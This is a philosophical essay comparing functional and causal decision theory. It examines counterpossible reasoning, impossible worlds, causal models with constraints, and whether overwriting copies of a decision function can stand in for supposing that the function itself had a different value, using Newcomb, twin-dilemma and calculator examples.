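One version of CDT relies on suppositions about as impossible as FDT's. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, discuss a scientist who must endorse or deny a deterministic theory and cares only about being right. With Lewis's miracles, she can reason that if the theory is true and determines that she will endorse it, then it would have been false had she denied it, so she would have been right anyway. Denying the theory therefore never looks worse than endorsing it, however confident she is in it. To prevent this, Williamson and Sandgren let her consider impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws are the same as ours but she does something they rule out. If she is 99% confident in the theory, endorsing it is then worth 0.99 and denying it 0.01, where being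 right is worth 1.

The past and the laws entail her act, so a world with the same past, the same laws and a different act contains a contradiction, just as a world where 7336 equals 7337 does. Williamson and Sandgren keep this contradiction from bringing in others by ranking worlds with more impossibilities as further from ours. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Daniel Nolan, a world where Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle, which is mathematically impossible, is much closer to ours than a world where every statement is true. A causal theorist who accepts this ranking can't dismiss FDT's suppositions merely for being impossible. She could avoid impossible worlds by adopting Williamson and Sandgren's other proposal, which reads the scientist's claim as about the *actual* world's laws. What she would have done in some other world then doesn't affect whether the claim is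 true.

Even if we allow impossible worlds, the causal theorist has an advantage. Her contradiction occurs at one time and place, and the ordinary laws of physics determine what happens when her hand closes on one box instead of two. Nothing follows from Hobbes's discovery, because he keeps it secret. An FDT agent, by contrast, needs her false value to change the predictor's forecast and the contents of box B but leave the US economy alone, and arithmetic has no rule for what else would be different if one of its truths were false.

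## What overwriting every copy achieves

An engineer can't change the value of a mathematical function, but she can find every machine that computes it on a certain input and overwrite each output with the same new value. No physical event comes closer to what an FDT agent supposes, which is that the function itself had a different value. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the overwriting and the supposition lead to the same payoffs.

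### One twin or both

Suppose the twins are two computers running the same program, which returns "defect". An engineer pauses the machines just before they send their outputs and overwrites one or both with "cooperate".

| Outputs overwritten | First twin's choice | Second twin's choice | First twin wins | Second twin wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | defect | defect | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| First twin's only | cooperate | defect | $0 | $1,001,000 |
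| Both | cooperate | cooperate | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The first twin gets $1,000 less in the second row than in the first. A CDT agent compares these two rows, since she changes only her own act. The first twin gets $999,000 more in the third row than in the first, and an FDT agent sees this as the difference between her two options.

Each comparison supports its own dominance argument. If the other twin's choice stays fixed, defecting pays $1,000 more whatever that choice is. If the two choices change together, only two outcomes are possible, and cooperating leads to the better one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that every way of constructing the alternatives has its own notion of dominance, so we can't use dominance to decide which way is right.

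The claim "if both machines had returned 'cooperate', each twin would have won $1,000,000" is justified because the engineer can make both machines return "cooperate". But the claim is only about the two machines. The value of the function they compute is still "defect" for this input, so both machines have miscomputed by Piccinini's definition. Yudkowsky and Soares might not accept this claim as a substitute for their own supposition. They compare CDT's way of imagining a different act to imagining that a well-functioning calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. An engineer who overwrites both twins' outputs makes the same kind of change to two machines.

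A defender of CDT can accept the claim too. Both sides agree that two cooperators do better than two defectors, but they disagree about what one twin should do when she controls only one machine. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) treats these questions separately. It scores a decision theory by what would happen if someone enforced it across a whole population, for instance through education, but the theory it proposes has each agent maximise a model of her *own* counterfactual utility. We can therefore judge a theory by the effects of imposing it on everyone, without asking each agent to imagine that she is changing everyone.

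### A single variable for both outputs

We can describe the double overwrite with one coarse variable, J, for the twins' joint output. The abstraction map gives J the value "cooperate" if both output registers hold "cooperate", "defect" if both hold "defect", and no value if they disagree. J stands for the registers' shared content, so unlike the variable for a sum, it takes a new value when someone overwrites them. A coarse model that contains only J and the winnings therefore cannot represent the second row of the table. Cooperation always wins more than defection in such a model, but only because the modeller left out the case in which one twin cooperates alone.

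The registers determine J by definition, so nobody can change J without changing them. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) lists other quantities of this kind, such as the average height of the students in a class, and treats it as impossible to intervene on such a quantity separately from the values that determine it. Ordinary causal models can't properly contain both the average and the individual heights, because they allow a modeller to set every variable at once, even to an average that doesn't match the heights.

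*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) extends causal models to allow such variables by supplementing the equations with constraints that every state must satisfy. In one example, the temperature is 35 °C (95 °F), and a patient will suffer heatstroke at 40 °C (104 °F) or above. If we set the Celsius variable to 40, the constraint makes the Fahrenheit variable 104, and the patient suffers heatstroke. But if we set the Fahrenheit variable to 104, the equation for the Celsius variable still gives 35, and no state satisfies both that equation and the constraint. Every claim about what would follow is then trivially true, including the claim that the patient would be fine. To get the sensible answer, we also have to *disconnect* the Celsius variable by deleting its equation, so that the constraint alone determines its value.

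To treat the twins this way, we should first give J a third value, "mixed", for when they disagree. Otherwise the model would have no state in which the engineer overwrites only one twin, although she can easily do so. The results of setting J to "cooperate" then depend on what we disconnect:

- If we disconnect neither twin, both equations still return "defect", and there is no solution.
- If we disconnect only the first twin, the second still returns "defect", and again there is no solution.
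- If we disconnect both, there is exactly one solution, in which both cooperate and each wins $1,000,000.

Setting J to "mixed" with both twins disconnected has two solutions. The first twin wins nothing in one and $1,001,000 in the other. Beckers and colleagues call an intervention like this *ambiguous*. Their example is a patient's total cholesterol, which includes a harmful kind, LDL, and a beneficial kind, HDL. Suppose for simplicity that these are the only kinds, with LDL at 120 and HDL at 70. Adding 10 to either would raise the total from 190 to 200, but with opposite effects on the arteries. "If the total had been 200" therefore doesn't determine what would have happened to the patient. "If both twins had cooperated" isn't ambiguous, because there is only one way for both to cooperate.

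A variable for the decision function's value would have only one possible value, as the variable for a sum did. Disconnecting the machines deletes their equations but not this constraint, so setting the function's value to "cooperate" never has a solution.

Constraints don't help us find the copies, either. Suppose a third computer, in a basement, runs the same program on the same input. If the definition of J includes this computer and we forget to disconnect it, the model has no solution, so we will notice the mistake. But if the definition leaves it out, the model has a solution in which the third computer still returns "defect".

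### A twin's decision rule

The engineer works from outside the problem and has access to both machines. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) consider what an agent inside the problem could be setting when she decides. In a *mechanised* causal graph, each ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of an agent's act is her *decision rule*. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from her rule to her act and to the mechanism behind the prediction, since the predictor responds to the kind of agent she is. If she chooses a rule instead of an act, she will take one box, and her reasoning requires only arrows that represent ordinary physical causation.

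In the twin dilemma, physical arrows aren't enough to make the twin's decision rule change with the agent's. In the version that MacDermott and colleagues use, the agent can see that her opponent has the same source code as she does. She knows that this code will compile into the same decision rule for both of them, but she can find out what the rule does only by deciding. An intervention on her rule can be understood in two ways. It could change the physical result of compiling *her* code, which may change her own act but won't change her twin's. The two rules are separate effects of the shared source code, so her twin's rule isn't downstream of hers in this graph. (One could also suppose a change to the shared code, but that is a different supposition.) The intervention could instead change how the code compiles in all cases, and then her twin's rule changes along with hers.

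MacDermott and colleagues call a graph with arrows of the second kind *logical-causal*, and they define FDT as choosing a decision rule in such a graph.

| What the agent sets | Kind of graph | Newcomb's problem | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her act (CDT) | physical | takes both boxes | defects |
| Her decision rule | physical | takes one box | defects |
| Her decision rule (FDT) | logical-causal | takes one box | cooperates |

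The middle row separates two features of FDT that are easy to confuse. An agent can get the million from the predictor just by choosing a rule, but she needs the logical arrow in order to cooperate with her twin.

That arrow also creates what MacDermott and colleagues call an epistemic problem for FDT. A CDT agent could in principle learn what she needs from a randomised trial, in which an experimenter finds similar agents facing the same problem, assigns each an act at random, and records what they win. The experimenter must be outside the system, so that a predictor couldn't have foreseen the assignments. MacDermott and colleagues can't describe any procedure, even in principle, that would reveal the effects of a logical intervention, and they conclude that FDT needs something like a formal theory of logical causality.

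Overwriting twins in pairs resembles the missing experiment, but it depends on the experimenter's decision, made before the trial, that each unit consists of two machines. She could take a thousand pairs of identical machines, choose half of the pairs at random, overwrite both outputs with "cooperate" in those pairs and with "defect" in the others, and compare the winnings. The averages would be $1,000,000 and $1,000, as FDT requires. If she had grouped the machines differently, or treated each one separately, she would have measured something else just as accurately.

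### Where there is no copy to overwrite

With identical machines, the grouping is obvious. It is less obvious when something seems to depend on a function that it never runs.

Take a predictor who proves a theorem about the agent. The agent's program gives one-boxing 3 points and two-boxing 5 points, and returns whichever option has more. The predictor reads the program and writes a short proof:

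1. The program gives one-boxing 3 points and two-boxing 5.
2. 5 is greater than 3.
3. So the program returns "both boxes".

The predictor leaves box B empty. She never ran the program, so unlike a simulator, she has no copy of its output to overwrite. If the engineer overwrites the output of every machine that runs the program, only the agent's own choice changes. The agent takes one box and gets nothing, as a CDT agent would expect.

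To get FDT's result, the engineer must also change something in the proof. The engineer could replace line 3 with "So the program returns 'one box'". If the predictor doesn't check her work, she will then fill the box. If she does check, she will see that line 3 doesn't follow, and may well correct it. The engineer could instead change line 1 so that one-boxing gets 7 points, and change line 2 to match. The proof would then be valid, but about a different program.

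Other predictors, such as the one who looks only at eye colour, are even further from running the agent's program, and the engineer would presumably leave their forecasts alone. But in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines a series of cases in which a simple physical process, such as a lesion, gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point in the series, a tiny physical change must switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one, which he finds very implausible. The engineer must also pick a point in the series at which to start overwriting the process along with the agent.

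A second difficulty arises when a copy would run only in a situation that never occurs. In what Yudkowsky and Soares call the mechanical blackmail problem, a blackmailer has written a program that, once started, will publish a secret unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each. She predicts perfectly how the agent would respond to a blackmail letter, and she starts the program and sends the letter only if the agent would pay. An FDT agent would refuse, so it never receives the letter.

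Suppose the blackmailer also makes her prediction by proving a theorem. No machine ever runs the agent's decision function on the input "the letter has arrived", so an engineer who wants to overwrite every copy has nothing to overwrite. The agent keeps her money whether the engineer meant to write "pay" or "refuse". Under FDT, however, the two outputs differ in value by $1,000, because if the function returned "pay", the blackmailer would have foreseen this and sent the letter.

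The engineer could leave a device that will write "pay" if the run ever starts, but the device alone has no effect because the run never starts. She would also have to change the blackmailer's prediction. Then the letter would arrive, the device would write "pay", and the agent would lose $1,000, as FDT predicts. But the engineer would have to know that the prediction should change, and she couldn't learn this by looking for copies.

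The third case needs no predictor. Machine A, the calculator that checks its own sum, adds 6288 and 1048 and then subtracts 1048 from the result. The distant machine B adds the same two numbers. The engineer wants to arrange things as if the sum were 7337, and she has at least three lists of places to choose from:

| Places she overwrites | A's register | B's display | Answer to A's subtraction | A's light |
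|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's register | 7337 | 7336 | 6289 | red |
| A's register and B's result | 7337 | 7337 | 6289 | red |
| Both of these and the answer to A's subtraction | 7337 | 7337 | 6288 | green |

The second list covers every machine that adds 6288 and 1048. The subtraction isn't on it, because taking 1048 from 7337 is a different calculation. But subtraction is supposed to undo addition, so if 6288 and 1048 really made 7337, we might expect 7337 minus 1048 to be 6288. On that view, she should use the third list. How much more arithmetic would have to change with the sum is a larger problem, but she has to make a decision about it even for this small machine.

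### Where the list comes from

The engineer can follow any of these lists, and a correct causal model will predict the result of each. If one engineer follows the second list and predicts a red light, while another follows the third and predicts a green one, they will both be right. Neither result is evidence about which light would have come on if the sum had been 7337.

This makes the method circular as a way of discovering what depends on a function. An FDT agent's graph has an arrow from her function's output to everything that should change with it. An engineer can use those arrows to work out which places to overwrite, or use a list of those places to draw the arrows, so the list and the arrows contain the same information. Yudkowsky and Soares had hoped to derive the arrows from observation and experiment, but an engineer needs that information before she can overwrite every copy.

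Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, make this starting point explicit. Their definition of a decision problem includes a *dependence function*, which gives the behaviour of each dependent part of the world for every policy the agent might adopt. They then ask when copies of the agent could account for that dependence. For example, we can model a 75% accurate predictor as tossing a coin, simulating the agent if it lands tails, and filling box B at random if it lands heads. Box B is then full with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75 if the agent takes one box, and ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = 0.25 if it takes both. The expected payoff is $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing.

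An engineer following this model would overwrite the agent and, when the coin lands tails, the simulation. But the actual predictor may have neither a coin nor a simulation.

Another of their examples makes the order of reasoning even clearer. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, her more indecisive twin Theodora will cooperate with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

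The formula gives Theodora a 1/6 probability of cooperating if Dorothea is certain to defect and 5/6 if Dorothea is certain to cooperate. Cooper and colleagues show that Theodora can be modelled as running three simulations of Dorothea, following the majority with probability 5/6 and doing the opposite otherwise. They derive the simulations from the formula, which is given in the problem, rather than from examining Theodora. That is legitimate for their purpose, which is to work out what follows from a given dependence, but an engineer can't use the simulations as evidence that the dependence exists.

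The blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* extends the problem to near-copies. If you are almost an exact copy of me, does your algorithm's output change when I suppose that mine does? The writer doubts that there could be an answer, since the question is how one mathematical fact would differ if another, equally fixed, were false. An engineer can overwrite my output alone or both of our outputs and measure what follows in each case, but those measurements don't answer the question.

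FDT's defenders have a good reply when the copies are exact. An engineer can find out which machines run the same program before she asks what depends on its output. She can compare the machines part by part and check, as Chalmers requires, that each would make all the transitions the program prescribes. These checks involve ordinary runs and overwrites. She can then follow the rule "overwrite every machine that passes", which gives each twin $1,000,000 without assuming any false mathematics. The list therefore isn't circular for exact copies, although she still needs a reason to adopt that rule rather than CDT's rule of changing one machine at a time.

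The defender might extend this approach to predictors who don't run the program. Cooper and colleagues suggest that if an agent believes something will act exactly as she does, perhaps she should treat it as an exact copy of herself. Taken alone, that test is too broad for FDT, because a gene that perfectly matched people's choices would pass it, and an FDT agent is supposed to ignore such a gene.

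A better test is to change the agent's program and see what else changes. The engineer could install a hundred different programs in turn, show each one to the theorem-proving predictor, and compare her forecasts with what the programs do. If the predictor is right every time, her forecast belongs on the list. The gene doesn't, because it stays the same whichever program the engineer installs. This seems to be the best evidence anyone could collect, and it separates predictors from lesions much as Yudkowsky and Soares want.

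Still, like Yudkowsky's appeal to replacing a parameter, the test only shows what would change if the agent ran a different program. The defender must assume that the forecast should change in the same way if we suppose that the same program had a different output. That assumption is natural for the predictor, but it leads to conflicting answers about machine A. In ordinary runs, the engineer can get a sum of 7337 by typing either 6288 and 1049 or 6289 and 1048. The light is green both times, but the answer to the subtraction is 6288 the first time and 6289 the second. Judging by these runs, the light should be green when the sum is 7337, but it is red if she overwrites every machine that adds 6288 and 1048.

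## How to suppose that the function itself had another value

Overwriting the output of every computation of 6288 + 1048 does not change the sum. To say what would follow if the sum were 7337, we need a theory of counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals with impossible antecedents. Philosophers have proposed several. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, every counterpossible is true, which would leave an FDT agent with no sensible way to compare her options.

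### When every answer is true

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis explained counterfactuals in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. Roughly, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true if B holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. In no possible world do 6288 and 1048 add up to 7337. No world can therefore be a counterexample to "if 6288 + 1048 were 7337, the display would go blank", so the conditional counts as true. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, calls this view *vacuism* and names Timothy Williamson as a defender. (He is not the Williamson who co-wrote *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*.)

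Proofs by contradiction, such as the proof that there is no largest prime, fit well with vacuism, the view that every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is true. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz notes that mathematicians accept "if A were the case, B would be the case" whenever they can derive B from A, even if B is a contradiction. He concludes that FDT is "doomed" if its agents have to suppose things this way, because anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. For example, if FDT in fact returns "one box", then had it returned "both boxes", box B would have been empty, and it would also have contained a million dollars and a round square.

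Yudkowsky and Soares start from a general formula for expected value, which multiplies the value of each outcome by the probability that it would come about if the agent took a given option, and adds up the results. Newcomb's problem has four outcomes, worth $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and nothing. Suppose a vacuist agent is certain that her function returns "one box". She must then also be certain that each of the four outcomes would come about if it returned "both boxes". Each outcome therefore has probability 1, so two-boxing is worth $2,002,000, compared with $990,000 for one-boxing. If she is instead certain that her function returns "both boxes", one-boxing is worth $2,002,000, so in either case the option she is certain not to take looks better.

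A blog post, *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, tries to turn this to FDT's advantage. We can prove that 0 = 1 if we suppose that FDT returns something it doesn't, but not if we suppose that it returns what it really does. So we could discard each option that lets us prove 0 = 1 and keep the one that is left. The post presents this as speculation and admits some obstacles. For instance, nobody has written FDT as a system of axioms, and failing to find a proof of 0 = 1 doesn't show that there isn't one.

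I think a worse problem is that the idea picks out whatever output a function has, whether or not that output is any good. A function that always returned the worst option would pass the same test, since supposing that it returned anything better would also let us prove that 0 = 1.

### Worlds in which sums are false

Daniel Nolan, Francesco Berto and others hold that some counterpossibles are false. Like Williamson and Sandgren, they rank both possible and impossible worlds by how close they are to ours. On their view, a counterpossible is true if its consequent holds in the closest worlds where its antecedent holds.

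Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, discuss an example from biology that brings out the appeal of this view. Some North American cicadas have a life cycle of 13 years and others have one of 17. One explanation is that both numbers are prime. A cicada with a 14-year cycle would coincide with predators that have cycles of 1, 2, 7 or 14 years, whereas a 13-year cicada coincides only with those that have cycles of 1 or 13 years. Ecological conditions restrict the cicadas to between 12 and 18 years, and within that range the primes are the safest choices. Now compare two counterpossibles:

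- If 13 also had the factors 2 and 6, these cicadas would not have 13-year life cycles.
- If 12 also had the factors 5 and 7, these cicadas would not have 13-year life cycles.

The first seems true, because 13-year cicadas would then meet predators with two-year and six-year cycles. The second seems false, because the change it supposes would only make 12 a worse choice than it already is. Vacuists must say both are true. They can reply that people judge such sentences by habits that work for ordinary counterfactuals but mislead them here. That may be right, but it doesn't help an agent who needs the answers to differ.

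Impossible worlds allow for different answers but don't determine what the answers are. A world where the sum is 7337 and the display shows 7337 seems closer to ours than one where the display goes blank, since the blank display is an unnecessary departure. The self-checking calculator, machine A, is a harder case. It adds 6288 and 1048, subtracts 1048 from the result, and turns on a green light if it gets back to 6288 and a red one if it doesn't. It is unclear whether the closest world where the sum is 7337 has a green light or a red one. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek thinks that arguably no single ranking of worlds suits every case, and that we should tailor rankings to particular uses.

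### Changing one fact and holding the rest fixed

Baron and colleagues give a method for choosing what else changes. They start from how people handle ordinary counterfactuals. To judge "if Suzy had not thrown the rock, the bottle would not have broken", we hold some facts fixed, such as everything up to just before the throw. We then change the fact in the antecedent and follow the consequences through whatever we left free. They treat a mathematical antecedent in the same way:

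1. Pick out the mathematical structure and the physical one that the conditional is about, and hold fixed the link between them. For the cicadas, the link is that numbers represent lengths of time in years.
2. Change the mathematical fact and hold the rest of mathematics fixed. If a contradiction results, hold less fixed and try again. Stop at the largest amount that produces no contradiction. If there is more than one such amount, choose the one that interests you.
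3. Work out how the physical structure would have to differ for the link to survive.

In the second step, Baron and colleagues answer the familiar argument that a false sum leads to 0 = 1, as 5 + 7 = 13 does when we subtract 12 from both sides. They reply that this reasoning relies on too much of actual arithmetic. If John wore a green jacket to a photo shoot and we ask what would have happened if he had worn his blue one, we drop the fact that he wore the green one. Otherwise we would conclude that the blue jacket would have been green. In the same way, when we suppose that 5 + 7 is 13, we should drop the fact that it is 12.

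In the cicada example, they replace multiplication with *multiplication\**, which gives 13 for 2 and 6 but otherwise agrees with multiplication. A stretch of 13 years then divides into six two-year periods or two six-year ones. The cicadas would do badly with a 13-year cycle, so the first conditional is true. The same method makes the second false.

Near-addition, which differs from addition only for 6288 and 1048, does the same job for the calculator. In the first step we hold fixed that A's register receives the sum of the two numbers, whatever it is. In the second we suppose that the sum is 7337. We then find that two claims about subtraction can't both stay:

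- 7337 − 1048 = 6289.
- Adding 1048 to a number and then subtracting 1048 leads back to that number.

If we keep the first claim, which saves as many particular results as we can, the machine gets 6289 and the light is red. If we keep the second, which saves a law, 7337 − 1048 has to be 6288 and the light is green. But 6289 + 1048 is also 7337, and subtracting 1048 from that would now give 6288 instead of 6289. To save the general rule for 1048, we must also change a second sum, for example by making 6289 + 1048 equal 7336, and adjust subtraction to match.

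| What we hold fixed | Register | Answer to the subtraction | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link, and the results of subtraction | 7337 | 6289 | red |
| The link, and the rule that subtraction undoes addition | 7337 | 6288 | green |
| The circuit's separate steps | 7336 | 6288 | green |

The last row drops the link. If A's circuit adds column by column, it uses only sums of single digits, never the fact that 6288 + 1048 is 7336. Near-addition leaves the single-digit sums unchanged, so a circuit that used them would still store 7336. The same is true of a predictor who simulates an FDT agent one step at a time. If each step gives its usual result, her simulation will end with "one box", even though we are supposing that the function returns "both boxes". To make her forecast change, we have to hold fixed that it matches the function's value and drop the assumption that every step gives its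 usual result.

Baron and colleagues admit that it is clearer which fact to give up in the jacket example than in arithmetic, but they regard this as a difference of degree. Every counterfactual requires deciding what to hold fixed, and they let the context determine that. This seems reasonable for someone explaining an insect's life cycle, who already knows what she wants to explain. It works less well for an agent who will win a million dollars if the light is green, because we can't reasonably tell her to hold fixed whichever part of arithmetic interests her.

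Schwarz raises a similar question about the decision function: if we suppose that FDT returned a different output in one problem, may we hold fixed its outputs in all the others? If we may not, the theory can give odd advice. A different output might gain the agent $10 in this problem but also change the output in another problem, where the change would cost her $1,000. She would then have to give up the $10 because of a choice she isn't making.

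The method favours holding the function's other outputs fixed, as near-addition keeps all other sums the same. But the supposed function would then have an arbitrary exception, which is unlikely in a rule for comparing payoffs. Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma have the same payoffs, so a rule that returned "both boxes" for the first would probably return "defect" for the second. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* asks whether we should imagine a different procedure or the same one with a single exception, and finds no answer in FDT.

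### Can one fact change alone?

Baron and colleagues compare multiplication\* to a "surgical strike" on the number 13, but Kasirzadeh argues that it turns into a "doomsday attack on number theory". In her calculation, multiplication\* gives 13 for 2 and 6, and 12 for 3 and 4. Since 6 is 2 × 3 and 4 is 2 × 2, both results are values for 2 × 2 × 3. So 12 equals 13, which is the kind of contradiction the method was supposed to avoid.

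She considers several ways out and rejects each one. We could forbid replacing 6 with 2 × 3, but mathematics would be much less useful. We could remove 12 from the whole numbers, but every whole number is supposed to have a next one, and 12 is the one after 11. Or we could change 2 × 3 or 2 × 2 as well, but we would end up with numbers quite unlike the ones used to explain the cicadas.

Her calculation leaves out the brackets. Multiplication\* gives 2 × (2 × 3) = 13 and (2 × 2) × 3 = 12, which contradict each other only if multiplication\* is associative, meaning that the placing of brackets makes no difference. Baron and colleagues could give up associativity. Near-addition isn't associative either, since 6288 + (1 + 1047) is 7337 and (6288 + 1) + 1047 is 7336. Both operations are consistent, and each is an ordinary function that anyone could program into a calculator.

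Even so, Kasirzadeh is right that Baron and colleagues claim too much when they write that multiplication\* preserves the theorems of multiplication apart from the disruption to 13. For example, it breaks the theorem that every whole number above 1 is either prime or a product of primes in exactly one way, ignoring order. Under multiplication\*, the primes 2, 2 and 3 can make either 12 or 13. She asks what would then happen to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

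Baron and colleagues give a general answer to complaints of this kind: we need only remove the contradictions that bear on the question. When we suppose that Suzy didn't throw the rock, we don't ask whether she meant to throw it and her arm didn't move. They compare the remaining contradictions to a lump in a carpet, which we can push away from the part of the room we care about. Goldbach's conjecture is probably far enough from the cicadas for this to work. In machine A's case, the contradiction bears directly on the question, because the light tests whether subtraction undoes addition.

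Another option is to accept some contradictions and use a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction doesn't entail every statement. Baron and colleagues mention this option but see no need for it in many cases. Kasirzadeh replies that such a logic doesn't make every contradiction acceptable. Somebody would still have to show that "13 is prime and not prime" is one we can tolerate. We also couldn't use a weaker logic to work out the colour of the light, since it only stops us from concluding that the light is every colour at once.

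We must also choose which links between mathematics and the world to hold fixed. Whole numbers represent many things besides the life cycles of cicadas. Baron and colleagues imagine a change to arithmetic that makes squares behave like cubes. If every link held, gravity would weaken with the cube of distance instead of the square, galaxies wouldn't form, and there would be no cicadas. So they hold fixed the link between numbers and cicadas' life cycles and let the others break.

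An FDT agent could do the same by keeping the links from her function to her act and to the prediction, and letting any link to the US economy break. This directly answers MacAskill's worry that she would have to suppose a different economy. But someone has to justify keeping only those links, and Baron and colleagues decline to do this even for the cicadas. They assume from the start that the right counterpossibles are true and ask what we would have to hold fixed to get that result. They leave open whether it is reasonable to hold those things fixed ("And so we pass the buck").

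### Probabilities under an impossible supposition

An FDT agent also needs probabilities, and Schwarz doubts that she can have coherent ones under the supposition. If she supposes that the sum is 7337, she should presumably stay certain of elementary arithmetic, such as the Peano axioms (a short list of principles from which all ordinary sums follow), because if she doubted whether 0 differs from 1, her calculations would be worthless. But the axioms entail that the sum is 7336. By the laws of probability, whatever follows from something certain is also certain, so 7336 has probability 1. The supposition gives 7337 probability 1 as well. The two answers exclude each other, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 1, but they add up to 2.

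Part of the case for FDT depends on this. Yudkowsky and Soares say it satisfies a *representation theorem* by James Joyce, which shows that anyone whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected value. Schwarz replies that Joyce's theorem assumes that probabilities remain coherent under a supposition, and that when we suppose an act, the act takes place. In blackmail cases, FDT breaks the second condition. If we suppose that the agent's function returns "refuse", she probably never gets a letter and so has nothing to refuse.

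Kocurek offers an answer to the problem about coherence. He accepts that FDT needs impossible suppositions only for agents who are certain which algorithm they run, but he thinks that even these agents can have proper probabilities. His example is the supposition that A and not-A are both true, which seems to give each of them probability 1 when their probabilities should add up to 1. He points out that "not" may mean one thing in the agent's reasoning and another in the laws of probability, which we state in our own language. Intuitionist logicians don't accept that every statement is either true or false, so they may not be certain of "A or not-A". We can still describe their beliefs with ordinary probabilities if we use different symbols for their "not" and ours. In the same way, an agent can give probability 1 to "A and not-A" in her sense of "not" and probability 0 to it in ours.

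We can treat "plus" similarly. While the agent supposes that 6288 + 1048 is 7337, we read her "+" as near-addition. She can then be certain of the sentence "6288 + 1048 = 7337" and also be certain that the two numbers have the ordinary sum 7336. However, she can't keep all of the Peano axioms in her new sense of "+". One of them is that adding the next number gives the next sum. Since 6288 + 1047 is 7335, it follows from that axiom that 6288 + 1048 is 7336. Reinterpretation makes her probabilities coherent, but she no longer accepts every sentence she used to call elementary arithmetic.

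On Kocurek's account, the agent shifts what her own words mean while she reasons, and then asks what holds in various worlds when she describes them in the shifted words. She may seem to have changed the subject from numbers to words. Baron and colleagues reject a view of this kind, on which someone who supposes that 17 isn't prime is really imagining that "17" names another number. They object that people can suppose the Riemann hypothesis true and can also suppose it false. One of these suppositions is impossible, but it would be strange if that one were about the meaning of a phrase while the other were about mathematics. Kocurek's proposal is subtler than the view they reject, because the agent doesn't imagine a world where people speak differently.

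This gives her something definite to do with machine A. She looks for pairs, each made up of an interpretation and a world, in which the sentence "6288 + 1048 = 7337" comes out true, and checks the light in each:

- "+" means near-addition, and an engineer has built A with a circuit for near-addition. The register holds 7337, ordinary subtraction gives 6289, and the light is red.
- "1048" is a name for 1049, and somebody has entered 1049. The register holds 7337, the machine subtracts 1049 to get 6288, and the light is green.

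Both worlds are possible, and an engineer could easily arrange either. But the two pairs give different results for the light, as the two ways of holding subtraction fixed did. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists further readings of a false sum, including one in which the numbers to the left of the equals sign are in base 10 and those to the right are in base 16. Kocurek accepts that the range of interpretations is vast and that we need context to tell which are reasonable. He doesn't claim to have a complete theory, so his answer repairs the probabilities but doesn't specify which ones to use.

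### A variable for the sum

We can put all this into a causal model. Here are four equations for machine A, with a variable for the sum:

- Sum = 6288 + 1048
- R = Sum
- C = R − 1048
- L = green if C = 6288, otherwise red

The operation do(Sum = 7337) is well defined. It replaces the first equation with the constant 7337, so R becomes 7337, C becomes 6289 and the light is red. This creates no contradiction because the model contains only these equations and not the rest of arithmetic. Baron and colleagues model the cicadas in much the same way, with variables for mathematical statements that can be true or false.

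Now replace the equation for C with this one:

C = 6288 if R = Sum, otherwise R − 1048.

In this second model, subtraction undoes the addition whatever the sum is. The two models agree about the ordinary run and about every overwrite of the register:

| Intervention | Light in the first model | Light in the second model | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | green | green | green |
| do(R = 7337) | red | red | red |
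| do(Sum = 7337) | red | green | no run to observe |

We call a conditional *representable* if we can build a model that has a variable for its antecedent and gives a definite answer when we set that variable. "If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, the light would be red" is representable but not licensed, because no altered run can show which of the two models is right about it. The answer therefore depends on which equation the modeller chose.

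Reinterpreting the words doesn't settle what would follow if *addition* had a different value. An engineer can make "6288 + 1048 = 7337" true in its new sense by building a near-adding machine, but this only supports a claim about near-adding machines.

Baron and colleagues would say that this is too strict a test for a supposition. We can't make 17 composite, but we can't change the past either, and we reason about different pasts all the time. They are right that we can suppose things we can't bring about. But we have evidence about Suzy's rock that we lack about the sum. Although we can't undo her throw, we can observe what happens to other bottles when nobody throws a rock at them. We can't make a similar observation about the sum, because 6288 and 1048 have the same sum in every case.

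### What else could justify the model?

If we can't choose between the two models by experiment, we might be able to choose by considering what explains what. People who accept that 13's being prime helps to explain the cicadas may also accept the conditional about its factors, and with it a model in which the factors make a difference. An FDT agent could argue in the same way that the best explanation of why two distant calculators agree seems to involve the sum they both compute, so perhaps their displays depend on the sum in the way her graph requires.

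This approach is promising, but philosophers disagree about whether mathematical explanations work this way. *There Are No Mathematical Explanations* (2022) argues that they don't, and that extending the counterfactual theory of explanation to mathematics violates that theory's core commitments. Lange (2021), in *Challenges Facing Counterfactual Accounts of Explanation in Mathematics*, grants that counterpossibles about mathematics needn't be trivially true, but still thinks that an account based on them makes explanation too easy and fails to capture its direction.

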